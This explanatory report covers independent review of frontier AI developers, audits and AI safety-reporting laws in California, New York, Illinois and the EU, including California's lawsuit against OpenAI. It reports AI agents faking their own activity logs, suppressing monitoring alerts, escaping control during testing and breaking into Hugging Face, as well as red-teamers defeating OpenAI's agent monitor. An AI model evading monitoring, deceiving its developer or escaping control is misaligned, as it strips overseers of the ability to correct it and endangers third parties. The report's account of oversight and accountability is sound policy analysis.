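Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, a clear improvement on the terms of the spring review. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors at the largest banks. However, bank inspectors have legal powers that METR lacks.

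The evaluators may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Excluding the architecture could matter for safety. For instance, if a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, the model would be harder to monitor, and evaluators would want to know why. A person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks.

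SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, has much weaker rights. It had published a pilot review of an earlier Risk Report, and in October it was reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Because Anthropic must approve publication, outsiders couldn't tell whether an unpublished review was unfinished or Anthropic had refused to approve it. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after this review.

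Each new model needs such checks, because a review of a periodic report can easily miss a model released a month later. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a LessWrong post, argues that Anthropic relied largely on subjective evidence about that model's chemical and biological risks and disclosed no outside assessment based on non-public information. The post recommends an assessment like SecureBio's for every major release.

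By mid-October OpenAI had promised a similar arrangement but had not matched Anthropic's. It has let outsiders do narrower work. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities, according to a summary METR published on 22 October. METR had done similar work at Anthropic in March. Such findings may be easier to act on than a disagreement about the word "low", because engineers can fix a specific vulnerability without settling how large the overall risk is. But testers who stay three weeks can't check whether the company's later decisions take their findings into account.

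### Who chooses and pays the reviewers

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR doesn't accept payment for its assessments, although developers give it access to models and let it use them for free. In August 2026, METR reported funding commitments of about $71 million from the previous six months. Losing a developer's goodwill would therefore do less financial harm to METR than to a firm that depends on audit fees.

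METR still depends on developers for access. If Anthropic ended its arrangement with METR, METR would lose the evidence that makes its reviews valuable. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out sensible standards for independence, including that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. But evaluators who own no shares can still be tempted to soften their criticism so that they are invited back.

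Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own reviewers. Reuters reported that both had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though Anthropic later became more open in its negotiations. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the reviewers of a Risk Report, which limits the executives' choice, but the Trust is itself part of the company's structure. Reviewers would be more independent if an outside body appointed them for a fixed term and the developer could reject one only for a stated conflict of interest.

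Before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about the limits on access. Private interviews would help with the survey problem, because an employee may be more candid with an outsider than with a colleague who asks why she thinks the model is dangerous.

### External and internal audit

Most of METR's work on the Risk Reports starts from an argument Anthropic has written. An auditor would also check whether the company does what it claims. Such a check could have revealed that Anthropic's classifiers were not covering contractors' conversations, a gap that lasted eleven months.

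*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes audits in which auditors would have secure access to non-public information, verify developers' claims about safety and security, and compare their practices with relevant standards. The lowest of its four levels of assurance is an audit of particular systems over a limited period, and the highest is continuous checks designed to work even if the developer is trying to deceive the auditors. The levels would help readers see how much an audit should reassure them, since "independently audited" could otherwise mean anything from a week of reading documents to a year of testing.

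The higher levels would need many more people with rare technical skills, and a leak could help a competitor or an attacker. It would therefore make sense to start with a few very important claims that are easy to verify, such as which uses of a model a safeguard covers.

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Jonas Schuett, 2023) proposes an additional, internal check. Internal auditors are employees who assess how well a company manages its risks and report to the board instead of senior management. In the usual corporate model, the staff who build and run a product manage its risks, risk specialists support and challenge them, and internal auditors check whether both groups are doing their jobs. Schuett argues that internal auditors could find ineffective practices, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks, and receive whistleblowers' complaints.

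This would correct a weakness at Boeing, where the main internal channel for safety concerns did not lead to the directors. Internal auditors could also look at model architecture and customer data that Anthropic withholds from METR, with less risk of a leak. But Schuett acknowledges that they would slow some work, that senior managers could gain influence over them, and that they would be useful only if they could recognise bad practices. They would still be employees, and the public would not normally see their findings. An external auditor could check a sample of their work and report publicly on whether they were free to criticise management.

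### Information that outsiders can demand

Graders and reviewers depend largely on what a company chooses to show them. A disclosure policy can give outsiders a right to ask for more. In *When Does Transparency Improve Institutional Performance?* (2022), Honig, Lall and Parks tested whether such rights improve results in foreign aid. They studied about 20,000 projects in 183 countries, financed by 12 aid agencies, many of which had adopted policies that let the public request documents.

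The researchers found that projects improved when a policy included an independent process for appealing refused requests, but found no such benefit without one. The World Bank, for example, has a board of outside experts that hears some appeals. Officials have an incentive to refuse requests for embarrassing documents, and if nobody can overrule them, they may release only harmless information.

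They identified the effect from differences in when agencies adopted their policies. The following invented figures show the logic, with projects rated from 1 to 6.

| Agency's policy | Average rating before | Average rating after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure with independent appeals | 4.0 | 4.4 | +0.4 |
| Disclosure without independent appeals | 4.0 | 4.1 | +0.1 |
| No disclosure policy | 4.0 | 4.1 | +0.1 |

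Ratings rose by 0.1 at the agency with no policy, so only the additional 0.3 at the first agency counts as an effect of its policy. The agency without independent appeals gained nothing from disclosure. This comparison removes fixed differences between agencies and changes that affect all of them equally.

An agency that agrees to let outsiders overrule it may also be improving its management in other ways, which could explain some of the improvement. The contrast with policies that lack appeals makes this less likely, because an agency adopting any disclosure policy might also be in the middle of wider reforms. Another weakness is that agencies often rated their own projects. If openness made them grade more strictly, however, the study would understate the improvement.

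AI developers' voluntary arrangements seem to include nothing equivalent. A journalist or researcher can ask Anthropic or OpenAI for an internal test result, but the company can refuse without giving a reason. METR's right to dispute a redaction in public is the nearest thing to an appeal. A public dispute can embarrass Anthropic but can't make it release the text, and METR must argue its case without revealing what the text says.

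A developer could create a real appeals process by letting an outside panel read disputed passages and decide whether they fall into one of the agreed categories for redaction. The panel would need enough technical knowledge to recognise a trade secret and enough security to protect it. It would also need to decide within days or weeks, before the developer replaced the model.

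## Which safety reports does the law require, and what follows from a bad one?

Some governments now require AI developers to produce safety reports. The European Union's main requirements took effect in August 2025 and California's in January 2026. New York's and Illinois' begin on 1 January 2027. The three states set detailed rules on what developers must report, but largely let them decide how to respond to a bad report. The EU also requires developers to reduce the risks they find.

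| Law | What developers must report | To whom | When | If the report is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Risk from internal use; critical safety incidents; tests of each new model | Office of Emergency Services; the public for new models | Internal risk every three months or on another reasonable schedule; incidents within 15 days; new models by release | The developer must follow its own published rules |
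| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same | New office in the Department of Financial Services; the public for new models | Incidents within 72 hours; new models by release | Much the same |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Much the same, plus an independent audit | Emergency management agency and attorney general; the public for new models and audit summaries | Incidents within 72 hours; audits yearly from 2028 | Much the same |
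| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Serious incidents and possible remedies; under the code, a report on each model | European AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | Incidents without undue delay; model reports before release, with later updates | The developer must reduce the risk; the European Commission can demand restrictions or a recall |

### What California does with the reports

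California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places most of its duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 calculations. Such a company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, for example because a model evaded its developer's control.

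The summaries fill a gap, since developers' other reports are most likely to miss decisions to use a model internally. But nobody has to respond to them. Suppose a developer writes that a model its staff use every day has a 5% chance of escaping control with catastrophic results. The office must review incident reports, but it doesn't have to review these summaries, and SB 53 gives it no power to restrict the model. The developer may keep using the model unless its own rules forbid it.

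Those rules have some legal force in California. The developer must publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, which sets out how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The framework has to describe how the developer reviews risk assessments when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The developer decides which gates and triggers the framework contains, but if it breaks the framework, the attorney general can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

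This gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague. Suppose one developer's framework forbids releasing a model if testers can get past its safeguards in under ten hours, while another's only requires the company to "consider" the testers' results. Testers get past both companies' safeguards in four hours, and both companies release their models. Only the first has broken its framework, although the second may have taken just as great a risk.

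A developer can also rewrite an inconvenient promise. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days of making it. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025. If a developer made a material change with the same timing today, its justification could appear as late as 22 days after the release. The framework California enforces also does not have to match the voluntary policy a company advertises.

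The penalty is small for companies of this size. Even a company that just meets the revenue threshold takes in $1 million in about 18 hours. A developer that expected to earn much more than that by releasing a profitable model early would lose little by breaking a promise to wait, unless it also feared the publicity or a court order under another law.

### False reports and honest inaction

SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. It also forbids large developers to make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement is exempt if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. An engineer's sincere belief that a safeguard works would not protect the company if the company had no reasonable basis for saying so.

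A developer that reports a low risk without a reasonable basis may therefore owe a penalty, while one that accurately reports a high risk and does nothing may owe none. The rule should discourage the overly favourable reports that are common in IT projects, at least where a prosecutor could prove them wrong. It does nothing about the deaf effect, in which decision-makers ignore bad news. It may also encourage writers to replace a definite claim, such as "the classifiers cover all users", with a cautious one that is harder to prove false but less informative.

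The law also largely doesn't cover delay in finding a problem. The 15 days for reporting an incident start when the developer discovers it. Anthropic took about three months to discover the first break-in by its models. If that break-in had counted as a critical safety incident, a report two weeks after the discovery would still have been on time.

### Reports from employees to directors

California's whistleblower rules come closer to requiring a response. Large developers must let staff who work on the risk of critical incidents report dangers anonymously inside the company. Every month, the company must tell the person who made the report how its investigation is going and what it has done in response, even if it has done nothing.

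At least once a quarter, the company must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone the report accuses. At Boeing, no complaint of this kind reached the board. Directors don't have to act on what they receive, but they would find it harder to claim they didn't know if shareholders later sued them under the *Caremark* duty.

Staff can use the channel California requires to report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if nobody has broken a rule. Anthropic's own channel is narrower and covers only breaches of its scaling policy. However, California's law defines "covered employee" narrowly, so a product engineer who finds a dangerous fault may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

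An employee who suffers retaliation can sue without waiting for the attorney general. Once she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This demanding standard should make managers more careful about punishing employees who report problems than a policy the company can change at will would.

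### New York and Illinois

New York requires the same frameworks and public model reports as California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. All three laws also require developers to send state officials risk assessments and incident reports, according to DLA Piper (2026). New York's new office can make rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), so it could eventually ask for more useful reports. Legislators dropped earlier plans for audits and whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

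New York's 72-hour incident report can be due later than California's 15-day report, because California's clock starts when the developer discovers the incident. New York's starts when the developer has determined that a critical safety incident occurred, according to the governor's memo on the deal, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). If staff discovered an incident on 1 March and the company's lawyers concluded on 20 March that it qualified, the California report would be due on 16 March and the New York report on 23 March. A company that wanted more time would have a reason to prolong its investigation.

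Only Illinois requires audits. A large developer must hire an independent third party every year to check whether it complies with its framework, starting in 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law sets detailed requirements for the auditor's competence and conflicts of interest. According to Carahsoft, a technology vendor, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send the report to state officials. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

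An audit of this kind could catch a gap like the one in Anthropic's classifiers, but it is much less likely to catch a framework that is too weak. A company that promised to "consider" its test results could do so and still release a dangerous model, and an auditor could truthfully conclude that it had complied. The audit therefore independently validates claims about procedure, but readers still have to judge whether the procedure is good enough.

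### Europe's duty to reduce the risk

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning that their advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm, for instance to public health or security. Under Article 55, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, developers must assess and mitigate such risks. They must also report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the European Commission's AI Office. A developer that described a serious risk accurately and then ignored it would break the mitigation duty, even if its own framework allowed it to go ahead.

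The code of practice for these models sets out the details. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model before putting it on the market and update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. They also promise to go ahead only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable. This commitment can stop a model from going ahead, but the developer chooses the criteria for "acceptable" and makes the first judgement itself. The research centre CSET expects the code's safety chapter to set a minimum standard far above current industry practice.

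The code also commits signatories to correcting the causes of serious incidents, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Signing is voluntary, but the underlying duties apply either way. Under *Article 55*, a developer that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model, and require a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, 3% would be $600 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million for a single violation.

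These powers make a bad report more consequential in Europe, but the Commission does not have to recall a model when the reported risk reaches a particular level. The Act also focuses on models that companies put on the EU market, so it is less suited than SB 53 to an unreleased model used only inside an American company.

### The White House accord

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an accord on what he calls "super intelligence". CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a statement of principles under which the companies voluntarily accept "robust internal controls". The Associated Press reported that the accord also provides for an outside auditor and a board committee.

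An auditor and a committee could allow bad news to bypass the chief executive. But the accord is voluntary, so a company would not break any law by ignoring its auditor or never hiring one. It might be liable for falsely telling customers or investors that the audit had taken place.

### What public shareholders add

Once a developer sells shares to the public in the United States, it must maintain *disclosure controls*. These procedures are meant to ensure that when staff have information investors are entitled to, it reaches the executives who decide what to disclose. The chief executive and chief financial officer must certify in each quarterly and annual report that they have evaluated these controls. Both therefore have a personal reason to make sure they hear about any serious safety finding that could affect the company's finances.

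Investors and regulators can also sue over misleading statements. Suppose a company warns in its annual report that its models "could" break into other companies' systems, when executives know that one already has. The warning may mislead investors by presenting a past event as a mere possibility.

But securities law protects investors, and a danger to the public counts only if it would matter to someone deciding whether to buy the shares. A company that fully discloses such a danger has met its duty to inform investors, even if it then carries on as before. Shareholders might sell, which could influence executives more than a $1 million penalty would, or they might decide the profits are worth the risk.

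### Has a required report changed anything?

As of December 2026, no report required by these AI laws seems to be publicly known to have led a regulator to act or a developer to change its plans. The laws are new, and the reports to California are exempt from public records requests, so a report could have had such an effect without the public knowing. The Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature its first yearly report on critical safety incidents on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It will contain only anonymous, combined information and doesn't have to include what developers did after each incident.

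The break-in at Hugging Face could have been the first important test. But an official from the office told a state hearing in August that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, the news site Mission Local recounts. An incident qualifies only if it fits one of four descriptions:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
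- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

The last description comes closest, because the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. The evaluation tested hacking ability, so arguably OpenAI had not designed it to elicit deception of its own staff. But OpenAI could answer that the episode didn't show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Either way, a company decides first whether its own incident qualifies, and officials who never receive a report have little basis for questioning that decision.

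OpenAI disclosed the incident anyway, and later asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's proposal to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach other companies' security. That requirement would help with both slow discovery and the narrow definition. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. OpenAI had opposed that bill, which included yearly audits, and the governor vetoed it in 2024.

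California acted by another route. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation, subpoenaed OpenAI and sued it on 16 November. His two claims rest on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI made these reports to an investigator after a public scandal, and there is no sign that SB 53 had required them.

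The court could order remedies that the reporting laws don't provide for. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. The penalties he seeks are less threatening, at $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, but the court might count violations differently.

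Bonta also uses OpenAI's own disclosures against it. He cites its statement that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts, and its published finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out over a problem every major developer has identified. Other developers may conclude that they should publish less, much as World Bank staff became guarded with their evaluators. Publishing less is also risky, however, because Bonta accuses OpenAI of hiding the extent of the problem too, and his office says the company has not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

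The case may show whether managers ignored a warning. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped before the attack, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, but the outside investigators it let in could study only the period from 26 June to 13 July. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated or corrected the problem. A court can order OpenAI to produce the messages staff sent in May and the replies. No judge has yet ruled on any of the allegations.
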